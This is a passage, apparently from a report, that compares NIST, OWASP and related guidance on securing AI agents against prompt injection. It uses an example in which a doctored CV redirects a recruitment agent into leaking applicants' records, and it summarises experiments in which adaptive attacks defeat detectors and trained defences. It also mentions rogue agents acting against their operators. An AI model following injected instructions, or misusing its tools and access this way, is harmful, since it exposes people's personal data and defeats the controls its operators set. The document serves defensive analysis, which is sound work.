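The explanation of AC-06 begins with the aim of making the model available only to authorised people. This protects the model from outsiders, but defending against the CV attack means protecting other people's data from the model. NIST expects permissions to change as the system moves from training to deployment and maintenance. The rule of thumb that David C passes on would require them to change during a single run, when the agent opens a CV. The outline links AC-06 to two attacks in the taxonomy, model poisoning and data poisoning. None of the outline's eleven worked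 examples refers to the entries for prompt injection, which the taxonomy treats as an attack on generative AI.

The wording on commands is more worrying as a model for later overlays. NIST suggests that software should look for commands in the input "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified", a comparison David C considers dangerous. A parser can recognise a database command by its syntax, but it can't recognise a polite request in English to send records to an auditor that way.

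An overlay can change a control's requirement, fill in details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, or add to the explanatory discussion. All eleven examples add to the discussion, and one also suggests when to scan for vulnerabilities, but none changes a requirement. If an overlay for agents followed this pattern, it would explain what least privilege means for an agent but would not add a rule about untrusted text. However, NIST asked reviewers whether the catalogue needed new controls, so such a rule is still possible.

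The agent volume, NISTIR 8605D, may take a long time to appear, as it comes last in the series. The January timetable called for drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026, and for the whole series to be final in 2027, "pending available resources". On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page still offered only the January outline for download and listed single agents and groups of agents among its "proposed use cases". NIST describes these groups as working with "limited human supervision", so a control that relies on a person to approve each action would fit them badly.

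NIST is also preparing a broader document, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which is still a preliminary draft. It follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so it is likely to state what an organisation should achieve and leave the choice of controls to documents like the overlays.

### Comments and identity

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked for public comments on agent security. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, submitted on 9 March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wrote that agents could greatly speed up the federal government's work but warned against deploying them without properly considering the dangers.

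Since then NIST staff have written mostly about identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The series covers identity, authentication (proving who or what is making a request) and authorisation (deciding what the requester may do).

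If the recruitment agent works under a recruiter's account, the database cannot easily give it fewer rights than she has, and the log will not show which of them made a query. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. It would not stop the CV attack, though, because the agent in that case already has its own account and uses it correctly. The database can verify which agent sent a query, but not whose text prompted it. To stop the attack, authorisation would have to take account of what the agent has just read.

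In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updates. This is consistent with the limits on defences that the taxonomy describes. But when an agent has email access, monitoring often detects an attack too late to prevent harm.

### Rogue agents and the prompt injection exception

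The most concrete American text on agent privileges so far covers incidents in which agents act on their own against their operator's intentions, rather than prompt injection. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Townsend (2026) reported on them for the security trade press in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. *Key Practices* is intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

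Practice 1.1 recommends limiting an agent's access to information, systems and tools "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks". This is a loose design recommendation, since the company defines the tasks. Practice 1.5 is more precise. It recommends limiting network access, "via a strict allowlist where possible", and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. An allowlist names the permitted destinations and blocks all others, so an assessor can inspect it. It would stop the recruitment agent from uploading records to an unlisted website. But the list would have to include the company's mail server, which the agent uses to send email. To stop the CV attack, the company would also need to limit who the agent can email.

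NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task. That is sensible for an agent that might stray on its own, but it is weak protection against prompt injection, in which the attacker's text competes with those instructions. Practice 1.8 is more useful, advising operators to set up security controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. As in section 3.3.3 of the taxonomy, the designer assumes that the model will misbehave and relies on controls outside it.

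The document's central definition is of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA classify anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed, so an injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know whether an agent went wrong by itself or because somebody attacked it. But the applicants whose records have leaked suffer the same harm in both cases, and access limits would reduce it in both.

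The exclusion matters most after an attack, because the later practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. An employer that lost two hundred records to a doctored CV could reasonably conclude that these practices did not apply, although the footnote does not exempt it from other rules on data breaches. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised the publication on 3 December for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism applies especially to victims of prompt injection, because the document's definition leaves out the attack that harmed them.

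## OWASP's lists for language-model applications and for agents

OWASP's volunteers rank prompt injection as the biggest risk to language-model applications, whereas the American practices for rogue agents leave it out of their central definition. The volunteers also describe what an agent should be able to do in more detail than ETSI's provisions or NIST's taxonomy do. Each entry in their two lists describes a risk, gives examples and recommends mitigations. The lists are not standards, and OWASP does not specify how many of the mitigations a system needs or how well they have to work.

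Neither list is a compliance framework, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes, so a company cannot conform to either list or breach it. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, says auditors and large buyers still treat OWASP's documents as a baseline. An employer might ask in a procurement questionnaire whether a recruitment agent "covers the OWASP Top 10". A vendor with a phrase filter could answer yes, and the employer would have no clause to cite in dispute.

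### Which list applies to the recruitment agent

The older list covers language models used as one component of an application, while the newer list covers models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP first made this distinction in the 2026 edition of the older list, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, which makes security scanners. The recruitment agent belongs under the newer list because it calls tools and changes records.

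OWASP's lists for components and agents overlap. Excessive Agency, the entry on tools and permissions, is in the list for components, although a model without tools could hardly have too much agency. OWASP cross-references the lists and advises teams to read both. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests sorting systems by what they can do, rather than as components or agents. For each AI component, a team would ask whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. An employer that asked these questions about its recruitment agent would find the database and the email tool straight away. But it would have to know that the agent exists. Mend.io, which sells software for finding such components, thinks very few large companies have a reliable inventory of them.

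### Mitigations for prompt injection

The 2026 entry on prompt injection, LLM01, covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to Respan, the input can be text, an image, a sound recording, a tool's output or the agent's stored memory. If the recruitment agent keeps notes on applicants and copies the hidden sentence into them, the sentence can redirect the agent again weeks later, when it reads the notes for another vacancy, and a filter that checks CVs on arrival would not catch that.

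According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP considers the most effective approach to be for designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, then limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary from a software vendor, lists input segmentation, least-privilege access to tools, and human approval for consequential actions as the mitigations.

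Input segmentation separates untrusted text from instructions within the prompt, for instance by marking where a CV begins and ends. This is weaker than architectural separation, because the same model still reads both parts and still has its tools. The other two measures would be loose design requirements if a buyer made them binding, because the permissions that least privilege allows depend on how the company describes the agent's tasks, and the company also decides whether an email to an applicant is "consequential".

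OWASP had recommended similar measures before. Its 2025 edition (OWASP, 2024) listed seven measures against prompt injection. Restricting the model's privileges came fourth, after instructions in the system prompt, checks on the format of outputs, and filters. A team following the list in order would have started with measures that an attacker's prompt can override. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, a practitioner who writes as rharang complained that the edition put too little emphasis on access control. Rharang also wanted OWASP to be more forceful about security controls, since a system prompt is "basically public" and should contain nothing that security depends on. The 2026 edition addresses much of that criticism by putting containment ahead of attempts to control the model's behavior.

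### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Excessive Agency, now LLM03, is the more useful entry for anyone deciding what an agent may do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The 2026 edition keeps that definition. The cause could be a hidden sentence in a CV or a mistake by the model.

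OWASP divides the problem into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The examples in the table are OWASP's, as reported by Respan, and the last column shows how each measure would apply to the recruitment agent.

| Root cause | Example | Measure | For the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool that only needs to read a mailbox can also send | Offer fewer tools, with fewer functions | Replace the general email tool with one that sends only interview invitations |
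| Excessive permissions | A read-only tool connects through an account that can also change and delete data | Restrict the account behind each tool | Let the account open one applicant's record and write only the score |
| Excessive autonomy | A high-impact action runs without anyone confirming it | Require a person's approval | Have a recruiter approve each message with free text |

All the measures in the table are design requirements, and some are fairly easy to check. In the 2025 version, OWASP advises developers to limit an agent's tools "to only the minimum necessary" and adds that a system that doesn't need to fetch web pages should not have a tool for doing so. An assessor can compare the agent's tools with its specification and remove any that it doesn't call for. ETSI's provision on superfluous functions may not cover tools.

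ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 also deals only with permissions, and an agent can do harm even when its permissions aren't excessive. If the recruitment agent could send only a standard rejection letter, a doctored CV could still make it reject every other applicant for the post. Each letter would be within its permissions, and the fault would be letting the agent send them without anyone's approval.

The 2025 version has a gap where an agent reads text from strangers. In OWASP's example, a tool that should read one user's documents connects through an account with access to everybody's. The remedy is to give the tool only the current user's rights, which protects users from each other. But the recruitment agent's current user is the recruiter, who may open every applicant's record, so an agent with exactly her rights could still leak all two hundred. Under the rule of thumb David C passes on,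 the agent would drop to the rights of the applicant who wrote the CV, which protects everyone else from that applicant.

### A policy engine between the model and its tools

The 2026 edition has a stronger answer. According to Respan, it says that credentials and the ability to change data should sit in ordinary trusted code, and that privileged calls should go through a "deterministic policy engine" that checks their intent and arguments again when they execute. A policy engine is a program that allows or refuses each proposed action according to a set of rules. "Deterministic" means that the same request always gets the same decision, however persuasively the model words it.

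In the CV attack, software with such an engine would record the task, which is to score applicant 118, before the model sees the CV. If the model then reads the hidden sentence and tries to retrieve the records of everyone who applied, the engine would refuse because the request covers records other than number 118. If the model still tries to email the outside address, the engine would refuse again because the address is not the recruiter's. Both refusals would go into a log, where a security team could find them.

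The engine can easily check whether an argument such as a record number matches the task, but intent is harder to check. If the model has to explain why it needs two hundred records, its explanation may repeat the CV's claim that the hiring manager wants an audit. The engine is safe only if it takes the intent from something recorded before the model read untrusted content. A company could follow OWASP's advice as Respan words it and still build an engine that accepts the model's own explanation.

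A policy engine can also restrict permissions that are dangerous only in combination. For example, a rule could block the agent from sending free-text email in any run in which it has opened a CV, even though reading CVs and sending email are both legitimate parts of its work. This would implement David C's rule of thumb in code. OWASP recommends using a policy engine but leaves the employer to come up with a rule like this.

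Two other entries in the 2026 list support the same design. Under Sensitive Information Disclosure, OWASP counts the arguments of a tool call as output, which should go through the same classification and redaction as an answer on screen. In the CV attack, the two hundred records are in an argument of the email call, so a redaction program that checked only the agent's final summary would miss them. Under Improper Output Handling, OWASP's rule is to treat the model as an untrusted user and validate its output before another component uses it.

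### What else changed from the 2025 edition

Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept the top two places. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, and Unbounded Consumption, the risk of runaway use and cost, made the biggest climb, from tenth to sixth. OWASP added no new categories but extended existing ones. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which covers everything the application gives the model without showing the user, including tool descriptions. Those descriptions would help an applicant write a better hidden sentence, because they show the agent's tools and their names.

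The 2026 list reordered the entries, so LLM06, which was Excessive Agency in 2025, is now Unbounded Consumption. A contract that calls for "controls for LLM06" without giving a year could now require a vendor to cap its customers' bills but not to limit the agent's permissions.

OWASP also moved its references to other frameworks into one appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti lists all nine, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE ATLAS. They do not include the EU AI Act, the UK code, ETSI's standard or NIST's taxonomy of attacks. CyberSaint nevertheless advertises that both OWASP lists "map cleanly" to obligations under the AI Act. A vendor could use an OWASP mitigation as evidence that its measures are appropriate under Article 15, but it would have to make that argument itself. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has since published a separate crosswalk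 to industry frameworks, dated 1 September 2026.

### A fooled model that breaks nothing important

In the opening of the 2026 list, quoted by Invicti, the project's leaders tell developers, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They advise building the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools the model.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that when it first appeared three years earlier, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could mostly avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Model makers keep improving resistance to manipulation, but he thinks attackers improve faster.

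OWASP now puts its advice to cut back tools and permissions at the front and applies it to all ten risks. The 2025 entry on excessive agency already told developers to do this, whatever made the model malfunction. Several commentators nonetheless present the advice as a break with the past. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still offered some hope of a model that would resist being fooled. That is more true of the edition's emphasis than of its content.

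As a requirement, the advice specifies an outcome for the whole system and leaves the means open. It avoids the main problem with ETSI's "withstand adversarial attacks", which readers could take to mean that the model itself must resist. Many systems can also meet it. Hayes pointed out that permissions can be deterministic even when a model is not, and that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, the result is a minor logged event rather than a breach.

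"Important" is the weak word because OWASP does not define it. Each company decides what counts, much as ETSI lets operators set controls by their own tolerance for risk. An employer may think of its payroll and trade secrets before applicants' records. Some agents also do important things every time they work, such as scoring job applicants. A hidden sentence that inflates one applicant's score breaks nothing from the employer's point of view, but another applicant may lose the job because of it. Limits on access do not prevent that, so if the score matters enough, the employer has to check it some other way or stop using a language model to produce it.

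Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with the advice in principle but expects the industry to respond with ever more gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew on each run. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt. He also thinks that restricting an agent makes it worse at finding and closing its own security gaps.

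The objection has some force against approval steps, which depend on a person understanding what an agent is about to do, but less against limits on access. An administrator who restricts a database account to one record doesn't need to predict what the agent will try, because the database will block access to any other record, whatever the reason. Even fast detection comes too late for records that have already been emailed out. Maccherone's approach suits harm that can be undone, such as a wrong score in the database.

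Mend.io argues that a model cannot set the limits on its own damage, and that a checker built on the same family of models is likely to have the same blind spots. NIST's taxonomy contains a similar warning about detectors. Mend.io also argues that the model's vendor should not supply the checks, but it sells independent checks and so has a commercial interest in that argument. A policy engine made of ordinary code does not share a language model's blind spots, even if the model's vendor writes it.

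### A ranking from votes and incidents

OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders said that one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' judgment, but that a one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the two sources differ widely.

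They differed widely on prompt injection. Practitioners put it first, while the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten.

A simple calculation shows how prompt injection could still finish first. Suppose the vote and the incident record each give a risk a score between 0 and 1, though OWASP may not have scored them exactly this way. A risk with a perfect vote score and no incidents would score 0.75 overall. A risk with a perfect incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to overtake it. Prompt injection's first place therefore mainly reflects what practitioners fear, and the new incident data could do little to change it.

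The leaders attribute the gap to what they call a "defense effect". They say security teams put so much effort into stopping injection that few successful attacks end up in public records, so "the public count understates the risk", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes them. This is plausible, since a low count may be partly the result of defenses and so doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

But the incident data cannot show whether this happened. A public count of incidents depends on how many attackers try, how many succeed, how many victims notice, and how many of those victims report it. The defence effect concerns only how many attackers succeed. Perhaps few criminals have tried prompt injection so far because stolen passwords still work well. Victims may also fail to notice. In the CV attack, the recruiter receives an ordinary summary and the database log shows a valid query, so the employer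 might learn of the leak months later without connecting it to a CV.

The choice of databases could also lower the count, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers use. An employer that built its own recruitment agent has no such product to report, and may prefer not to publicise what happened.

Incidents can also be hard to classify. The CV attack begins with prompt injection, succeeds because of excessive permissions and ends in the disclosure of personal data, so it fits three of OWASP's categories. A classifier that gives each incident a single label has to choose one of them, and a victim's report will probably focus on the lost data. Some injections may therefore already be counted under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

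To test whether defences explain the low incident count, OWASP would need figures on blocked attempts, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended systems of the same kind. If the leaders are right, the poorly defended systems should have many more incidents. Without such evidence, the low count has been taken to confirm that injection is dangerous, even though a high count would have been taken the same way.

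The treatment of misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software rely on, makes this more awkward. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. The leaders concluded that the voters had underestimated the risk, and moved the entry from ninth to seventh. For prompt injection, they concluded that the incident record understated the risk. Each conclusion may be correct, but the data does not show why practitioners' votes should outweigh the record for prompt injection but not for misinformation. Mend.io suggests that security staff think first of risks that involve an attacker. If so, that habit would raise the vote for prompt injection as well as lower the vote for misinformation.

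Invicti goes further than the leaders and says that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". That is hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that attackers are improving faster than models. Both can be true only if injections often succeed but the defences, mostly by limiting what the model can then do, keep the harm too small for anyone to report. This would be good evidence for OWASP's advice, but the incident record doesn't show whether it is happening.

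The evidence for excessive agency is better, because the vote and the incident record both moved it up the list. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the list, calls it the risk on which the two sources agree most clearly. But the category covers agents that do damage through their own mistakes as well as agents that an attacker has redirected, so the agreement supports limiting privileges in general, however many injections actually occur.

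### Least agency

OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025, eight months before the new edition of its older list for language-model applications. The agent list's central principle is least agency, which Aikido, a security software company, summarises as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits what it may decide for itself, such as which tool to use, how many steps to take and when to act without asking. Sotiropoulos and colleagues advise organisations to avoid giving agents autonomy they do not need, because it exposes more of the system to attack without adding value.

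The principle could remove much of the recruitment agent. Scoring a CV requires a language model, but ordinary software can acknowledge applications and send invitations once a recruiter has chosen a candidate, both at fixed points in the process. The model would then only score CVs and would have no email tool, so a hidden sentence could not make it send email. An employer that began with least privilege might instead have kept the agent in charge of the whole process and restricted the email account.

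OWASP's principle of least agency addresses whether a system should be an agent at all more directly than any document discussed so far. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-1 calls for a documented assessment before a project starts, but it concerns AI in general. Least agency is still imprecise, because autonomy has no unit of measurement. An assessor can count an agent's tools and the steps it may take without approval, but OWASP sets no maximum for either. A vendor that markets its agent as running the entire hiring process will describe a great deal of autonomy as necessary.

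### Goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse

Prompt injection has no entry of its own in the agentic list. Its effects appear under several headings, and the first three, ASI01 to ASI03, all apply to the CV attack. The table summarizes the main measures from the document by Sotiropoulos and colleagues and shows what kind of clause each would be if it were binding.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Main measures | Kind of clause |
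|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Treat all natural-language input as untrusted and pass it through injection safeguards; least privilege for tools; human approval for high-impact actions; regular attack tests | Loose design, with process for the tests |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | A permission profile for each tool; approval for destructive actions; a check on each call before it runs; limits on outgoing traffic | Design, precise in places |
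| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent exploits or inherits access it should not have | Short-lived credentials for each task; separate sessions; fresh authorisation for each privileged step | Design |

Goal hijack is the entry closest to what other documents call prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains that attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input to change its intended goals, which can lead it to leak data or take over a workflow for them. The hidden sentence changes the agent's goal in this way when it turns the task from scoring one CV into auditing all applicants.

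Vendors' summaries can be misleading about how strict OWASP's guidance is. In Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, the first mitigation for goal hijack is to "structurally separate" untrusted content, which sounds like architectural separation. In the OWASP original, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, the first mitigation is to pass untrusted input through the safeguards in the older list before it can influence the agent's plans or tool calls. Text that passes those safeguards still reaches the planning model. A reader of Akto's version might therefore build two components when one component behind a filter could satisfy the original.

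The entry on tool misuse is a better basis for a rule. It describes what happens in the CV attack, where the agent uses its own database and email tools with valid requests. Sotiropoulos and colleagues recommend a profile for each tool that sets its permissions, how often the agent may use it and where it may send data. For example, a database query tool would have read-only access, and a tool that summarises email would not be allowed to send or delete messages. An assessor can check these limits from the configuration without debating what the company's "functionality" requires.

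The recruitment agent needs its own profile because it has to write scores and someone has to invite candidates. Its database tool could be limited to reading one record and writing one field, and its email tool to sending a fixed template to that applicant. The examples show how precise a profile should be, but OWASP leaves the employer to write it.

Short-lived credentials are the measure under identity and privilege abuse that is most relevant to prompt injection. When the agent starts on applicant 118, a separate service issues a credential that gives access only to that applicant's record and expires after a few minutes. The hidden sentence can make the agent request more access, but the credential will not open another record. When the agent moves to the next CV, it gets a new credential and loses the old one. Clearing the session between CVs also stops an instruction in one application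 from affecting the next, unless the agent has saved it to its long-term memory.

OWASP ties an agent's credential to its task, which comes closer to David C's rule of thumb than anything in the AI Act, ETSI's provisions or NIST's taxonomy. Access changes with each task and can be limited to the person whose text the agent is reading. But that limit depends on how the employer defines the task, not on the text. If the task is scoring one CV, the credential covers one applicant, but if the task is filling a vacancy, it covers everyone who applied, and the attack works as before.

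Companies that sell identity software have been keen on this part of the list. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) presents the identity layer as the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. As with NIST's work on agent identity, though, the protection comes from limiting what each credential allows. An identity system makes narrow credentials easier to issue, but it will issue broad ones just as reliably.

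### From a list of risks to something an assessor can test

OWASP has long paired its lists with standards that turn general risks into specific, verifiable requirements. The Application Security Verification Standard, which covers ordinary web applications, tends to appear in contracts because its requirements can be verified, according to Respan. Version 5.0.0, published in May 2025, has roughly 350 requirements in 17 chapters. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard applies the same approach to AI systems.

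The Agent Control Standard, still at version 0.1, is meant for a later stage than a verification standard, which gives an assessor something to check before launch or at an audit. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September 2026 that it had received the control standard as a donation, and described it as extending the project's guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement". This means that software checks an agent's actions while the agent is working, as the policy engine does in the CV example.

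The wordings in the table are invented, to show how the same idea changes between a list, a verification standard and a runtime rule.

| Type of text | Invented wording | What an assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | "Minimise the permissions of the agent's tools." | Judges whether the permissions look excessive |
| Verification standard | "Verify that the account the agent uses while processing a CV cannot read another applicant's record." | Tries to open another record through that account |
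| Runtime rule | "Refuse any database call for a record other than the one named in the task." | Submits a forbidden call and looks for the refusal in the log |

The second and third wordings leave a vendor much less room for argument. But a requirement can be easy to test and still do little good. "Verify that the system checks every CV against a list of known injection phrases" would give an assessor a clear yes or no, yet an attacker could defeat the check by rewording the injection. Similarly, a runtime standard could require every tool call to pass through a checkpoint but let each company set the rules, so an employer could install a checkpoint that approves everything.

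OWASP's AI Testing Guide sets out methods and checklists for testing AI systems, and its GenAI Red Teaming Guide covers simulated attacks on the model, on the way developers have built it into an application, and on the running system. Respan recommends deciding before any test which of the ten risks a particular application can be tested for, and reporting the rest as untested. For example, a tester who can only chat with the recruitment agent may never upload a CV, which is the route strangers use, so a report of no successful injections would not cover that route. Even a high rate of resisted attacks applies only to "one run against one scope with one budget".

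OWASP's measures against excessive agency are already specific enough for buyers to rewrite as contract terms, filling in the tools, records and recipients for their own system. For example, an employer could require that its recruitment agent open only one applicant's record at a time and send only fixed email templates. A tester could then upload a CV containing a hidden instruction and check which requests the database and mail server block.

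## What experiments show about the measures the documents name

The measures in these documents fall into two groups. Training, detection and marking untrusted text make prompt injections less likely to succeed, while architectural separation, restricted tools and human approval limit what an agent can do after one succeeds. Researchers test the first group by attacking it and counting how often the attacks work. Architectural separation rules out certain actions whatever the model outputs, so researchers mainly need to measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

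### AgentDojo and a test from January 2025

Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank, each with its own tools. In every test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, but the data it must read contains an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

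In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, which the teams had not used during development.

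The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure is out of date. But the model was the same in both measurements, and a buyer who saw only the first would have thought it fairly safe.

CAISI also tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have remained hard even when repeated. The five tasks varied widely in both success rate and harm. An employer choosing a recruitment agent would therefore learn more from how often attacks make it leak records than from an average that also counts harmless emails.

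### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Defences often look effective because their inventors test them on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking and attacked each with methods suited to it. In the automated attacks, a program proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next text. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

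The table shows the results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Kind of measure | Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Marks part of the prompt; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, above 95% with adaptive ones |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% with fixed attacks, 96% with adaptive ones |
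| Detection | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate program flags suspicious text | Above 90% with adaptive attacks |
| Detection | PIGuard | The same | 71% with adaptive attacks |
| Hidden check | MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attack texts were not obviously malicious, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

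Nasr and colleagues let their automated attacks on detectors use the detector's confidence score, which an anonymous applicant would never see, and did not limit computing power to what an ordinary criminal could afford. The human contestants, however, had only limited information and feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the tests differed. They still consider detectors worth having, since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

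### Better models, and better attackers

Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection since then, probably partly because of a change in training. Nasr and colleagues had noted that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, but that image classifiers became more robust when developers kept generating new attacks during training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models by training an attacking model alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while finishing their tasks. In a replica of a public contest, the attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

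OpenAI then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of its direct injections. The company found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. If that holds for other developers, training protects an agent without reducing what it can do.

But GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse against indirect attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, an AI security testing firm, runs public contests and turns the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but failure rates differed sharply, and the more capable models were not always safer.

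The next table gives results on the Gray Swan benchmark from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. System cards are reports that developers publish about a model's tests. Both developers released successors to these models in November. The cards use almost the same number of attacks (1,810 and 1,804), but the safeguards differed, so small gaps between the companies' results mean little.

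| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Not given | 27.0% |

These are good results, but even at a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who can easily repeat the attack could still succeed. If each of 1,000 doctored CVs had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Anthropic makes a related point about email, where an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes.

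Claude Opus 5's results show how much a score depends on the attacker. When Anthropic launched the model, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked in 129 browser scenarios and that the Gray Swan rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. By September, Anthropic was reporting a rate of 4.8% on a set with 670 more attacks.

The change was far greater in coding. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on the same model in the same scenarios. Both versions were trained on the scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic considers much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions.

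Anthropic also tested detectors, called "probes", that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A detector like this helps most when an attacker gets only a few tries or when someone investigates each alarm.

The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, but only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic runs a classifier that detects dangerous cyber requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, and it passed on about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against cyber misuse had therefore exposed the system to these attacks, which an assessor would miss by testing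 Fable 5.1 alone.

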